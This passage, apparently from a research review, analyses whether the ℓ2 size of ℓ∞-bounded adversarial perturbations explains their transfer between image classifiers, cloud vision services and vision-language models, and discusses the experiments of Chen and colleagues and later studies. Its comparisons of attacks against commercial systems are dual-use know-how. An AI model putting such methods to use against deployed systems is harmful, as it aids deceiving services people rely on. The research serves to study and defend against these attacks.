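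This result rules out the simplest version of the size hypothesis, that any extra ℓ2 size helps. The added change must also point in a direction that increases the victim model's loss. For example, attack B has an RMSE of 7 and an alignment of 0.05. Adding independent noise with an RMSE of about 9.7 raises the total RMSE to 12, but typically changes the product of RMSE and alignment, 0.35, by only 0.025 in either direction. The alignment therefore drops to about 0.03. The perturbation is now 71% larger, but to first order it is no more harmful on average.

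### Curvature

The estimate uses the victim's gradient at the original picture, but the gradient can change well before the perturbation ends. The exact change in loss is ‖δ‖₂ times the average of ‖v‖₂ cos θ along the straight line from the original picture to the altered one, whereas the first-order formula uses only the value at the original picture. Hein and Andriushchenko use a similar integral to guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change a classifier's label.

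For many current models this is a poor substitute. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) shifted every pixel value by a random amount of up to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and compared the model's gradients before and after. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B, a transformer-based classifier, so noise with an RMSE of about 0.6 turned these gradients by roughly 50 and 70 degrees. The average was 0.90 for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and 0.98 or higher for three models trained to resist attack. The linear estimate should therefore hold over much longer distances for some victim models than for others.

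The gradient at the original picture also seems too local to predict the outcome for a single picture. Jiang and Chen ran momentum attacks with and without randomly resizing the picture at each step, and recorded which pictures switched between success and failure. Alignment at the original picture had a median correlation of only 0.02 with these changes across eight pairs of models. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps had a median correlation of 0.22, and a measure of the victim's margin over those steps reached 0.34. Even a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only 12% of the variance, so much of what decides a single picture's outcome remains unexplained.

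Theory that allows for curvature gives size a further role. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) adapts an earlier upper bound on transfer between two models. The bound applies only while

ℓ_min − rB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βr² > 0.

Here r is the ℓ2 limit, B the largest gradient norm, S an upper limit on the cosine similarity of the two models' gradients, β a limit on how fast the gradients change, and ℓ_min a minimum loss. Doubling r doubles the gradient term and quadruples the curvature term, while raising S from 0 to 1 increases the factor in the large brackets only from 1.71 to 2. But this is a worst-case limit, so it can't be used to measure how much of an actual attack's success comes from size. The curvature term is the most that curvature can add to the loss. In practice the loss may curve the other way, making a larger perturbation less effective than the linear estimate suggests.

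### Loss and misclassification are different things

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat when a model is confident and correct. With two labels it equals log(1 + e^−M), where M is the margin. At M = 5 the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the loss falls at a rate of only 0.0067 per unit of margin. Reducing the margin to zero would raise the loss by 0.03 according to the first-order estimate, but the true rise is 0.69, about twenty times as much. Applying the estimate to the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem. With two labels, this leaves the alignment unchanged because the gradients of the loss and the margin lie along the same line.

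A transfer success rate also counts only pictures whose margin falls below zero. In the linear approximation, a picture flips when RMSE × alignment exceeds a threshold that depends on its margin and the margin's gradient norm. Suppose every picture has the alignments in the first table. Attack A then fools all the pictures that B fools, plus those with thresholds between 0.35 and 0.48. The gain in success rate from the extra size can be large or zero, depending on how many pictures have thresholds in that range. An attack can also raise the average loss without changing the success rate, by increasing the loss on pictures it has already flipped.

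*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports results that are hard to reconcile with a proportional rule. It runs the same attacks from a standard ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ budgets of 4 and 16 and averages the transfer success rates over three victim models. At the larger budget, the rate rose from 2.8% to 6.2% for plain PGD, from 14.3% to 71.9% for OPS, which transforms the input picture, and from 6.9% to 51.4% for BFA, which uses a different attack objective. Because the ℓ∞ budget changes along with the ℓ2 size, this comparison does not isolate the effect of size at a fixed ε. The paper also warns that success at the larger budget may come from general damage to the picture, which gradient alignment would not capture.

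### What recent measurements of alignment show

Changing the surrogate model can matter more than changing the attack. In the same paper, plain PGD at ε = 16 reached 78.5% with a Swin-B surrogate trained to resist attack, compared with 6.2% with the standard ResNet-50. Better alignment is a natural explanation because, according to the paper, robust models are sensitive to similar regions of a picture, while the sensitive regions of standard models match only weakly. Perturbation size may also contribute, since robust models have steadier gradients, so fewer signs should flip between steps and the perturbation should end up larger. The contributions of alignment and size cannot be separated without the RMSE of both attacks.

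Several 2026 studies outside ordinary image classification found that gradient similarity predicted transfer only weakly. For example, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) attacked radar classifiers and tracked the cosine between the surrogate's and the victims' gradients. The momentum attack VMI-FGSM had the higher cosine for most of the run, but another attack, SSTA, transferred better. This is consistent with the decomposition, because the cosine between gradients doesn't measure the perturbation's size or final direction.

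*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between alignment at the original inputs and the damage from transferred attacks. The p-value was 0.70, which corresponds to about six pairs of models, far too few to rule out a real relationship. The paper also concludes that a poorly fitted surrogate caused the differences in damage that alignment was meant to explain. Random displacements of the same length did have alignments near zero, as the theory predicts.

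*FlyHack* (2026) gives the clearest example of size changing while gradient similarity stays the same. It tested 50 networks modelled on the wiring of a fly's visual system, with an average cosine of 0.137 between their gradients. Transfer rose from 15% when each perturbation was only as large as its own surrogate required to 61% at a common fixed bound, which fits the first-order picture. Ordinary convolutional networks of equal size still showed 50% transfer at the fixed bound despite a slightly negative average cosine of −0.076, which suggests effects that the gradients at the original input don't capture. However, that 50% rests on only 24 outcomes, and which family transferred better changed with the scaling.

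## The three experiments that proposed ℓ2 as the explanation

Chen, Tao, Ye and Huang concluded from experiments that transfer at a fixed ℓ∞ budget largely follows ℓ2 size, a stronger claim than the first-order theory supports. They published a five-page version at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in June 2023. A longer version, *Measuring ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021), adds the settings, the results for each victim model and a further test with exact success rates.

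### The set-up

The 1,000 pictures came from the ImageNet validation set, and ε was 16 throughout. The four surrogate models were VGG16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Six of the nine victim models (VGG19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, Inception-ResNet-v2, Xception and NASNet-Large) had ordinary training, and the other three were trained against adversarial examples. Three of the victims are deeper versions of surrogates, which makes transfer very easy for some pairs. For instance, plain PGD on VGG16 fooled VGG19 99.1% of the time, so a larger perturbation could hardly improve on it.

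The seven "attacks" are optimisers, meaning rules for turning a series of gradients into steps. Gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov momentum and Adam appeared earlier. L-Adam is Adam with a term that pulls pixel values towards zero. Chen and colleagues gave this term a weight of 10⁻¹², so L-Adam was probably almost identical to Adam. AdaBelief is a variant of Adam that takes longer steps when the gradient is close to its running average. M-SVAG is a form of momentum that shortens the step for pixel values whose gradient varies a lot.

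None of the optimisers used the sign function. For each image, the researchers chose the step size that gave the first step a preset RMSE. The attack then ran until the surrogate's loss reached a fixed value, or for ten steps at most. They wanted every optimiser to do equally well on the surrogate, so that surrogate performance could not explain any difference on the victims.

The paper gives the fixed loss as 0.03, but it is unclear what this means. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so a loss of 0.03 corresponds to a probability of 97%. Taken literally, this means the attacks stopped while the surrogate still gave the true label a probability of about 97%, and an image whose true label started at 90% met the condition before the first step, which makes little sense for an attack that tries to raise the loss. Perhaps the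 code measured the loss against a wrong label, in which case the surrogate gave that label a probability of 97%, or perhaps it rescaled the loss. The formulas in the paper support neither guess.

### Equal surrogate loss, unequal RMSE

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues ran all seven optimisers until each reached the common loss, then compared RMSE with transfer. They published the results as graphs and described the order in words. The table combines that order with the first-step sizes from the paper's appendix.

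| Optimiser | RMSE of the first step | Rank by final RMSE | Rank by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, L-Adam, AdaBelief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| M-SVAG | 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| Momentum, Nesterov momentum | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of gradient descent and M-SVAG, and the overall trend was the same for all four surrogates. But this is weaker evidence than seven data points would suggest, because the three Adam variants behaved alike and so did the two momentum methods, which leaves four distinct groups. Two random orderings of four groups would agree at least this closely one time in six. The repetition across surrogates helps, but the optimisers and their settings were the same each time. The one mismatch is also a small counterexample, since gradient descent changed the images more than M-SVAG did, but its adversarial examples transferred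 less well.

The ranking by final RMSE also follows the first-step sizes, which the researchers tuned separately for each optimiser. Some of this tuning was unavoidable because the cross-entropy gradient is small while the surrogate is confident and grows as the surrogate's confidence falls. Steps along the raw gradient therefore lengthen during the attack, while Adam's steps lengthen much less. But an attack with long steps is more likely to overshoot the target loss. If the Adam variants ended at a higher surrogate loss than the momentum methods, that alone could have improved their transfer. A table of the final losses would show whether they did.

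Adam also distributes its changes differently from gradient descent. Chen and colleagues removed Adam's bias correction, which normally compensates for the running averages starting at zero. For a gradient value g, the first update is then 0.1g / (√0.001 · |g|), or about 3.2 with the sign of g, regardless of g's magnitude. The first update is in effect a sign step, whereas gradient descent concentrates its change on the most influential pixel values. Comparing the two methods therefore varies both the size of the perturbation and its spread over the picture.

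Momentum methods came last in this experiment, even though MI-FGSM is popular because it usually transfers better than I-FGSM. This result supports the size hypothesis more than the overall ranking does. Momentum enlarges perturbations at a fixed number of sign steps but not at a fixed loss, and its transfer followed its RMSE in both cases. If momentum helped mainly by finding better directions, it should have kept at least part of its advantage at equal loss.

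It is less obvious why size should matter at equal surrogate loss. Perturbations that stopped at the same surrogate loss did not transfer equally well, which the simplest linear model cannot explain. In that model, the victim's gradient is a weak copy of the surrogate's plus unrelated noise, so the victim's loss should on average rise in proportion to the surrogate's, whatever the perturbation's size. One possible explanation is that an optimiser that reaches the target loss with very little change may have specialised to the surrogate, using features that other models do not share. Small size would then accompany poor transfer without causing it. A correlation across optimisers cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which size itself affects transfer.

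### A reward for distance

The second experiment changed the RMSE on purpose. Chen and colleagues added a distance term to the quantity that the attack maximises:

new objective = cross-entropy + γ · RMSE, with γ = 0.004.

The attack again stopped when the cross-entropy part alone reached its fixed value. RMSE and transfer both rose for every optimiser and every surrogate. This is much better evidence than the rankings because each optimiser serves as its own control. It also comes close to measuring the size effect directly.

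Chen and colleagues conclude that "the RMSE is the only factor that varies", but the new term also changes the route that the attack takes. The derivative of RMSE with respect to one value of the perturbation is

δᵢ / (N · RMSE).

The term pushes each pixel value further in the direction it has already moved, and pushes hardest where the value has moved most. Like momentum, this makes reversals less likely. Later gradients are therefore computed at different points, and clipping limits the values that reach the ℓ∞ bound first. The final perturbation has a larger ℓ2 norm than one made without the term, but it probably also has different signs in places and is distributed differently over the image. Any of these changes could improve transfer.

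The unclear loss scale matters here too. RMSE cannot exceed 16, so the distance term can add at most 0.064 to the objective. If the cross-entropy really was 0.03 at the end, the distance term could be twice as large as the cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy was several units, the distance term was a percent or two of the total, and its consistent effect is surprising.

A stricter experiment would take the finished perturbation, keep its signs and enlarge the values below the ℓ∞ limit. One could then plot transfer against RMSE for a fixed pattern of signs. This would still change the relative magnitudes, but it would remove the effect of the attack following a different optimization path.

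### Stopping at an RMSE of 15

If attacks affect transfer mainly through RMSE, fixing the RMSE should remove the differences in transfer between them. In the third experiment, each attack stopped when its RMSE approached 15, regardless of the surrogate's loss. For each surrogate, almost all of the seven optimisers then had nearly the same average transfer success rate. The paper presents this as its most striking result.

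An RMSE of 15 is close to the maximum of 16. In terms of squared change, it is 15²/16², or 88% of the most that the budget allows. To see what this does to the perturbation, let f be the share of pixel values that change by less than some amount a. The mean squared change is then less than f · a² + (1 − f) · 256. It has to equal 225, so

f < 31 / (256 − a²).

At most 16% of the values can therefore change by less than 8, half the budget, and at most 28% by less than 12. The mean absolute change must be at least 225/16, or about 14.1. Dividing this by the RMSE gives the cosine between the perturbation and its sign vector, which is at least 0.94. Any perturbation of this size is within about 20 degrees of a fully saturated one.

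The setting thus removes most of the differences between the optimisers. Nearly every value has to be close to +16 or −16, so neither gradient descent nor Adam can keep its usual pattern, and only the choice of signs can still differ.

That choice still allows very different perturbations. Two saturated perturbations that agree on three quarters of their signs have a cosine of 0.5, and two that agree on half are perpendicular. Random signs would give noise with the same RMSE but almost no first-order effect on the victim. Near-saturation does not guarantee equal transfer, so the flat lines need an explanation.

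The settings suggest one. To reach an RMSE of 15 within ten steps, Chen and colleagues used much larger first steps than before:

| Optimiser | First-step RMSE, equal loss | First-step RMSE, equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 8 |
| Adam, L-Adam, AdaBelief | 1 | 4 |
| Momentum, Nesterov momentum, M-SVAG | 0.01 | 2 |

The first step was about 27 times as large as in the first experiment for gradient descent and 200 times as large for the momentum methods, so the attacks differed substantially between the experiments. The steps can also grow sharply after the first one. When the surrogate classifies a picture with 99% confidence, the cross-entropy gradient is roughly a hundredth of its size once the surrogate is fooled. A second step along a gradient a hundred times larger would push the changes to most pixel values past the limit, and clipping would set those changes to ±16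 according to the gradient's sign. Gradient descent would then behave like a sign step taken from a point close to the original picture.

All seven optimisers start from the same picture and the same surrogate gradient. If their perturbations all end up matching the signs of gradients near that picture, they could be almost identical. Equal transfer would then be unsurprising, because the experiment would effectively have tested a single attack.

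One could check whether this happened by counting, for each picture, the share of pixel values that two optimisers push the same way. If they agree on 90% of the signs, the perturbations have a cosine of about 0.8, and their equal effectiveness is little evidence about size. If they agree on only 60%, the cosine is about 0.2, and equal effectiveness from such different perturbations would be strong evidence that direction matters less than expected. Measuring the perturbations' alignment with each victim's gradient along the path would show whether different signs happened to be equally useful. It would also help to know whether the optimisers fooled the victims on the same pictures or only on the same number of them.

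The experiment also needs a comparison at smaller perturbation sizes. At an RMSE of 8 or 10, an attack has much more freedom to choose which pixels to change and by how much. If the seven optimisers still transferred equally well there, saturation could not be the reason. The result at 15 does not show that the same holds at 7, the usual RMSE for PGD.

Finally, all seven attacks used the same loss and the same unaltered picture. None of the three experiments used random input transformations, losses that target the surrogate's internal features, or groups of surrogates, which are the techniques behind many of the strongest transfer attacks. So even if equal ℓ2 distance did remove the differences in transferability between optimisers, it might not remove those between attack methods in general.

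### The fourth test and its exact numbers

Chen and colleagues ran one more test, which they present as a deliberately unfair way to improve an attack. It includes input transformations and a different loss. It returned to standard sign steps of size 2 and changed only the stopping rule: the attack continued until the RMSE began to fall, rather than for a set number of steps.

They applied this rule to four attacks. DI-TI averages gradients over randomly resized copies of the picture (DI) and smooths the result to imitate small shifts (TI). DI-TI-MI adds momentum. SI-AoA averages gradients over darker copies of the picture and uses a loss that also suppresses the surrogate's attention map, an estimate of which regions the surrogate relies on. The fourth attack is plain PGD. The table averages the published success rates over the four surrogates and nine victims.

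| Attack | RMSE, usual rule | Transfer | RMSE, new rule | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.6 | 38.9% | 8.5 | 42.0% |
| DI-TI | 7.6 | 38.4% | 10.8 | 46.1% |
| SI-AoA | 7.5 | 47.6% | 10.8 | 52.5% |
| DI-TI-MI | 11.9 | 48.4% | 14.5 | 54.5% |

Transfer rose in all four rows. Chen and colleagues put the improvement at 20%. If that is a relative increase, it fits DI-TI, but the rise was 8% for PGD and between 10% and 13% for the other two. The new rule changes the number of steps as well as the RMSE, so these figures too are an imperfect measure of the effect of perturbation size.

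The effects of perturbation size and method can be roughly separated. Under the usual rule, adding momentum to DI-TI raised transfer from 38.4% to 48.4% and RMSE from 7.6 to 11.9. DI-TI without momentum gained 7.7 points when its RMSE grew by 3.1, or about 2.5 points per unit. Extending that line to an RMSE of 11.9 predicts 49.0% transfer, slightly more than the attack with momentum achieved. On the individual surrogates, the prediction is off by at most 2.3 points in either direction. Size seems to account for practically all of momentum's advantage here, although the prediction extrapolates a little beyond the data.

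Perturbation size can't explain how well SI-AoA transferred compared with DI-TI and DI-TI-MI. Under the new rule, SI-AoA had the same average RMSE as DI-TI, 10.8, but transferred 6.4 points better. Under the usual rule, its perturbations were slightly smaller than DI-TI's, yet it transferred 9.2 points better and came within a point of DI-TI-MI, whose RMSE was more than 50% higher. Most of the difference between SI-AoA and DI-TI comes from VGG16, where SI-AoA led by 21 points under the new rule, while on Inception-v3 it trailed by 2. The method therefore has a real effect in these data, but how large it is, and even whether it helps, depends on the surrogate.

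VGG16 also provides the clearest example of a larger perturbation transferring worse. Under the usual rule, PGD on that surrogate had an RMSE of 7.3 and a transfer success rate of 60.3%, while DI-TI had an RMSE of 8.5 and a success rate of only 43.1%.

Larger perturbations did not raise the average error rate of the most robust of the nine models, a ResNeXt-101 with layers that remove noise from its internal features. Averaged over the sixteen combinations of attack and surrogate, its error rate was 18.8% under the usual rule and 18.4% under the new one. Some of those errors would occur without any perturbation. The result fits the first-order theory if these attacks were poorly aligned with that model's gradient.

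### The recommendation, and what later work did with it

Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers report RMSE alongside the ℓ∞ budget and compare attacks at equal values of both. They regard this as a first step, since other measures of the change may also matter. Reporting RMSE takes almost no effort, and the tables of the fourth test are enough to justify it without the third experiment. They show some differences of 10 points that largely disappear once RMSE is taken into account, and others of similar size that do not.

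They also use the hypothesis to explain why FGSM often transfers better than PGD, although PGD is the stronger attack on the surrogate. The usual explanation is that PGD overfits to details of the surrogate that other models lack. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to FGSM's larger perturbation, and infer that size matters more for transfer than PGD's precise updates. This inference goes too far, because FGSM and PGD perturbations also differ in direction. Zhang and colleagues later claimed, more cautiously, that smaller perturbations at least partly explain I-FGSM's weaker transfer.

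Later studies have mostly tested parts of the hypothesis with other attacks, and none appears to have repeated the three experiments directly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) independently concluded that a larger ℓ2 norm at a fixed ℓ∞ norm can improve transfer. But *How to Choose* (2023) plots success rate against perturbation size for three attacks at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, and DI and TAIG reached higher success rates than DWP. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that size determines transfer regardless of the method.

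The recommendation has not become standard practice. Dai and colleagues still used ten steps of 1.6 at ε = 16 for their main comparison in October 2026. They also object to judging attacks at a single ℓ∞ budget, but they address this by varying ε and comparing image quality at equal success rates. In that comparison, the stronger attacks usually did less visible damage than the weaker ones. If their advantage came only from making larger changes, one would expect it to shrink or vanish there.

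*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, a malware study from November 2026, reports almost the same puzzling result as earlier work. Averaged over eight budgets, FGSM fooled the victim model 36.6% of the time and PGD 30.7%. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting, although PGD's perturbations were also about a fifth smaller.

Its published numbers allow a rough check. FGSM's RMSE equals ε here, and PGD's can be calculated from the reported size ratios. PGD at a budget of 0.075 had an RMSE of 0.059 and a success rate of 32.5%. Interpolating between FGSM's results at 0.05 and 0.075 gives 34.6% at the same RMSE. Over the seven budgets where such interpolation is possible, comparing the attacks at equal RMSE instead of equal ε cuts the average gap in success rate by about half, from 6.3 points to 3.3. The comparison is imperfect because PGD has the larger ℓ∞ budget in every pair. The study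 also covers only one victim, a random forest with 30 input features.

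## Tests on cloud services, with random noise and with more attack steps

FGSM also beat PGD in a much larger test against commercial image-recognition services, reported in the 2022 study *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. That study, which linked ℓ2 size to transfer independently of Chen and colleagues, also includes an experiment that replaces the gradient with random signs.

### Four commercial services

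The researchers attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined various surrogate models, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings, and tested each setting on 200 pictures for object recognition and 200 for judging gender from a face. The budget was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about 60% more than the usual 16. The researchers noted that some of the noise was mildly visible.

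The services return several labels, each with a confidence score. The researchers counted a picture as misclassified if no label equivalent to the true one scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. An attack could therefore succeed by lowering the correct label's score, even if the service returned no wrong label.

According to the researchers' slides for *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, the average misclassification rate in object recognition ranged from 6% to 23% across the services. The paper reports the effect of each attack as a regression coefficient. Adding up the coefficients gives these averages over the four services:

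| Attack | What it does | ResNet surrogates | VGG surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one full sign step | 21% | 31% |
| Step-LLC | one full sign step towards the least likely label | 22% | 26% |
| PGD | ten smaller sign steps | 14% | 16% |
| LLC | repeated smaller steps towards the least likely label | 14% | 13% |
| BL-BFGS, CW2, DeepFool | look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate | 9% | 9% |

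The rates generally rise with perturbation size. FGSM and Step-LLC change nearly every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget, while the three attacks in the last row make the smallest changes they can. But FGSM's ℓ2 size is practically the same for every surrogate, so the direction of the perturbation must explain why its rate was 10 points higher with the VGG surrogates than with the ResNets.

The researchers considered ten steps enough for PGD because its perturbations reached the ℓ∞ limit. But a perturbation can reach that limit in a few hundred pixel values while most of the others stay well below it, as the coin-flip model showed. PGD may therefore have done worse partly because its perturbations were much smaller in ℓ2 than the limit allowed.

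### What the correlations show

Across the attacks, the misclassification rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with ℓ2 size and at most 0.41 with the ℓ∞ norm. An appendix to *Transfer Attacks Revisited* argues that even the weaker correlation comes largely through ℓ2. The two norms had a correlation of 0.51 with each other, so an attack with a large ℓ∞ norm also tended to have a large ℓ2 size. To remove this overlap, the researchers calculated

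r(ℓ∞, misclassification) − r(ℓ2, ℓ∞) × r(ℓ2, misclassification),

where r is a correlation. Suppose ℓ2 size has a correlation of 0.85 with misclassification. The overlap alone would then give the ℓ∞ norm a correlation of 0.51 × 0.85, or 0.43, which is slightly more than the highest value observed. The remainders were between −0.04 and −0.07 on the four services. Strictly speaking these are covariances, and converting them to correlations gives −0.05 to −0.08, which is still close to zero.

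This is good evidence that ℓ2 size predicts success better than the ℓ∞ norm in this mixture of attacks. But it isn't a test at a fixed ε, because the minimum-distance attacks stop once they fool the surrogate, even if they haven't used the full budget. These attacks have small perturbations and low success rates, which strengthens the correlation with ℓ2. They may transfer poorly because they barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary, and a larger perturbation in the same direction would cross it by more.

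Comparing the single-step attacks with their iterative versions is fairer, since all of them reached the full ℓ∞ limit. The single-step versions did 7 to 15 points better. This is consistent with a size effect, but the two versions' perturbations also differ in direction.

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 40 combinations of attack and norm on CIFAR-10, and the ℓ∞ versions generally transferred best. But they used a limit of 1.0 for every norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this allows an ℓ∞ attack to change pixels across the entire colour range, while an ℓ2 attack on these small images is limited to an RMSE of 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ∞ versions also distorted the images most, so they may well have transferred better because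 their perturbations were larger, not because of the choice of norm.

### Random signs instead of a gradient

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested the effect of ℓ2 size directly by changing every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. It redrew the signs until the picture fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 draws. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. The paper based its conclusion about ℓ2 size partly on this test.

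The paper doesn't give numbers for two baselines. It only plots the services' accuracy on unaltered pictures at different thresholds, and it doesn't report a rate for random noise without the selection step. Results for the minimum-distance attacks can roughly substitute for those on unaltered pictures, because these attacks change the image so little.

Like the random noise, FGSM changes every pixel value by 0.1 up or down, so the two perturbations have almost the same ℓ2 size. They differ only in their signs, so any gap in misclassification on the same pictures would measure the benefit of following the surrogate's gradient.

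| Service | Minimum-distance attacks | FGSM, ResNet surrogates | FGSM, VGG surrogates | Selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18% | 30% | 39% | 39.1% |
| AWS | 2% | 14% | 23% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 1% | 14% | 25% | 25.4% |
| Baidu | 14% | 26% | 37% | 36.7% |
| Average | 9% | 21% | 31% | 29.4% |

The first three columns again come from adding regression coefficients. The regression assumes that an attack adds the same number of points on every service, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rows.

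On average, the noise did about as well as FGSM with VGG surrogates and 8 points better than FGSM with ResNets. This is surprising because, under the first-order theory, random noise should be nearly harmless compared with a gradient-based perturbation of the same size.

The 1,000 draws can't have given the noise a useful direction. In the 512 by 512 pixel pictures used here, a random sign pattern typically has a cosine of about 0.001 with the surrogate's gradient, and the best of 1,000 would reach about 0.004. FGSM's cosine would be around 0.6, judging by those that Cheng and colleagues measured on other models.

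However, the noise draws may have selected pictures that were easier to attack. It is unclear whether the researchers still sent a picture to the services if no noise pattern fooled the surrogate on it. Leaving such pictures out would raise the noise's success rate, because the remaining ones would tend to be hard to classify even without noise. The same study found that pictures the surrogate misclassified before any attack produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as the others, and often much better. This selection could explain why noise beat FGSM with ResNet surrogates.

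The large budget is another likely reason. In the earlier example based on Fawzi and colleagues' theory, noise needed an RMSE of roughly 20 to change a label, and a budget of 25.5 allows that much. Noise this large may make pictures harder to recognise or push the true label below the confidence threshold.

Smaller random noise causes far fewer errors. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested VGG19 and ResNet-50 with random perturbations drawn from a ball with ten times the ℓ2 radius of the adversarial perturbation. The networks misclassified at most 2.5% of ImageNet pictures under any of 2,000 draws. For an adversarial RMSE of 0.05, ten times as much noise would have an RMSE of 0.5, about a fiftieth of what the cloud services received.

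The random-noise test supports a size effect, but a rather uninteresting one, because large perturbations can cause errors without exploiting anything the surrogate and victim share. The small gap between noise and FGSM also suggests that these surrogates' gradients were poor guides for attacking the services. Some of the surrogates were trained on only about 4,000 images in ten classes.

When the gradient is good, the signs of the perturbation matter a great deal, even at a fixed size. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested a "noisy" FGSM in which only a chosen share of the gradient signs are correct. On ImageNet, at a budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%. If the other signs are random, the ℓ2 size is the same however many signs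 are correct. The attack targeted the model that supplied the gradient, so the result shows how much direction matters when the perturbation doesn't have to transfer.

### More steps and larger steps

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer limit to how much perturbation size can explain transfer. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and the usual ε of 16. With a fixed step size, I-FGSM transferred better as they added steps. With a fixed number of steps, it transferred better as they made the steps larger, especially when there were few of them. The perturbation's ℓ2 size increased along with transfer in both cases.

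With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. FGSM already has almost the largest ℓ2 size that the budget allows, so I-FGSM's ℓ2 size is at most about equal and can't explain its advantage. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that ℓ2 size is one factor among several. In the terms used here, the method effect favours I-FGSM.

A likely reason is that I-FGSM recomputes the gradient as the picture changes, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original picture. At first this advantage is too small to make up for I-FGSM's smaller perturbation. As I-FGSM's perturbation grows towards the maximum, FGSM's advantage in size shrinks and its poorer direction matters more.

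Transfer rose with more steps and then levelled off, which also casts doubt on overfitting as the explanation for I-FGSM's poor transfer. If overfitting were the main problem, more steps should have made transfer worse. With the usual ten steps of 1.6, an attack is unlikely to use its full budget.

More steps also make an attack stronger on the surrogate, which could improve transfer by itself. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three loss functions suggests that this effect is small. Each attack took 20 steps of size 4, but the three attacks differed greatly in how low they made the surrogate rank the true label among its 1,000 labels.

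| Loss function | Average rank of the true label on the surrogate | Average transfer success rate over five victims |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 390 | 69.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 69.8% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 71.3% |

The strongest attack on the surrogate gained only about 2 points over the weakest. It pushed the true label down roughly twice as far on the victims as ordinary cross-entropy did, but this rarely changed whether a victim was wrong. The gains from extra steps therefore probably depend more on the size and direction of the perturbation than on the surrogate's final loss.

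*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compares MI-FGSM with LI-Boost-MI, a version that makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts. At ℓ∞ budgets of 8, 10 and 12, LI-Boost-MI transferred better than MI-FGSM did with a budget 2 units larger. The paper interprets this as better use of the budget rather than a benefit from larger perturbations. But MI-FGSM's RMSE is typically about three quarters of its budget, so it would be around 7.5 at a budget of 10, while LI-Boost-MI's could be as high as 8 at a budget of 8. The comparison shows that LI-Boost-MI uses the ℓ∞ budget more efficiently, but ruling out a larger ℓ2 size would require measuring it.

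### Vision-language models

Newer studies of vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, report both ℓ2 size and transfer. The attacks in these studies are targeted, meaning that they try to make the model describe the altered picture as if it were a different picture chosen by the attacker. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the attacks below on 100 pairs of pictures at ε = 16 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The RMSE column shows their normalised ℓ2 values converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

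| Attack | RMSE | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| AttackVLM | 10.5 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| SGHA-Attack | 9.9 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| FOA-Attack | 9.2 | 44% | 45% | 87% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 40% | 40% | 85% |

These results give no evidence that larger perturbations transfer better. On GPT-6 Astra, the rank correlation between RMSE and success is about −0.2, but seven attacks are too few to distinguish that from zero. SSA-CWA comes close to the maximum ℓ2 size and still does much worse than M-Attack, whose perturbations are 40% smaller. Some of these gaps come from the attacks' different surrogates rather than from how each attack uses its surrogate.

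A larger perturbation probably helps less when the attack is targeted. Heavy noise can stop a model from recognising a dog, but it is very unlikely to make the model describe a particular bus. The cloud study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found a similar pattern. According to its slides, FGSM led the minimum-distance attack CW2 by 12 points when any failure to recognise the picture counted, and by 5 points when the service had to return the same wrong label as the surrogate.

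Perturbation size still matters if the attack has a good direction. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested M-Attack on GPT-4o at three budgets.

| ε | M-Attack's RMSE | M-Attack's success | AttackVLM's RMSE | AttackVLM's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 26% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 8 | 5.1 | 82% | 5.6 | 1% |
| 16 | 9.2 | 95% | 10.5 | 2% |

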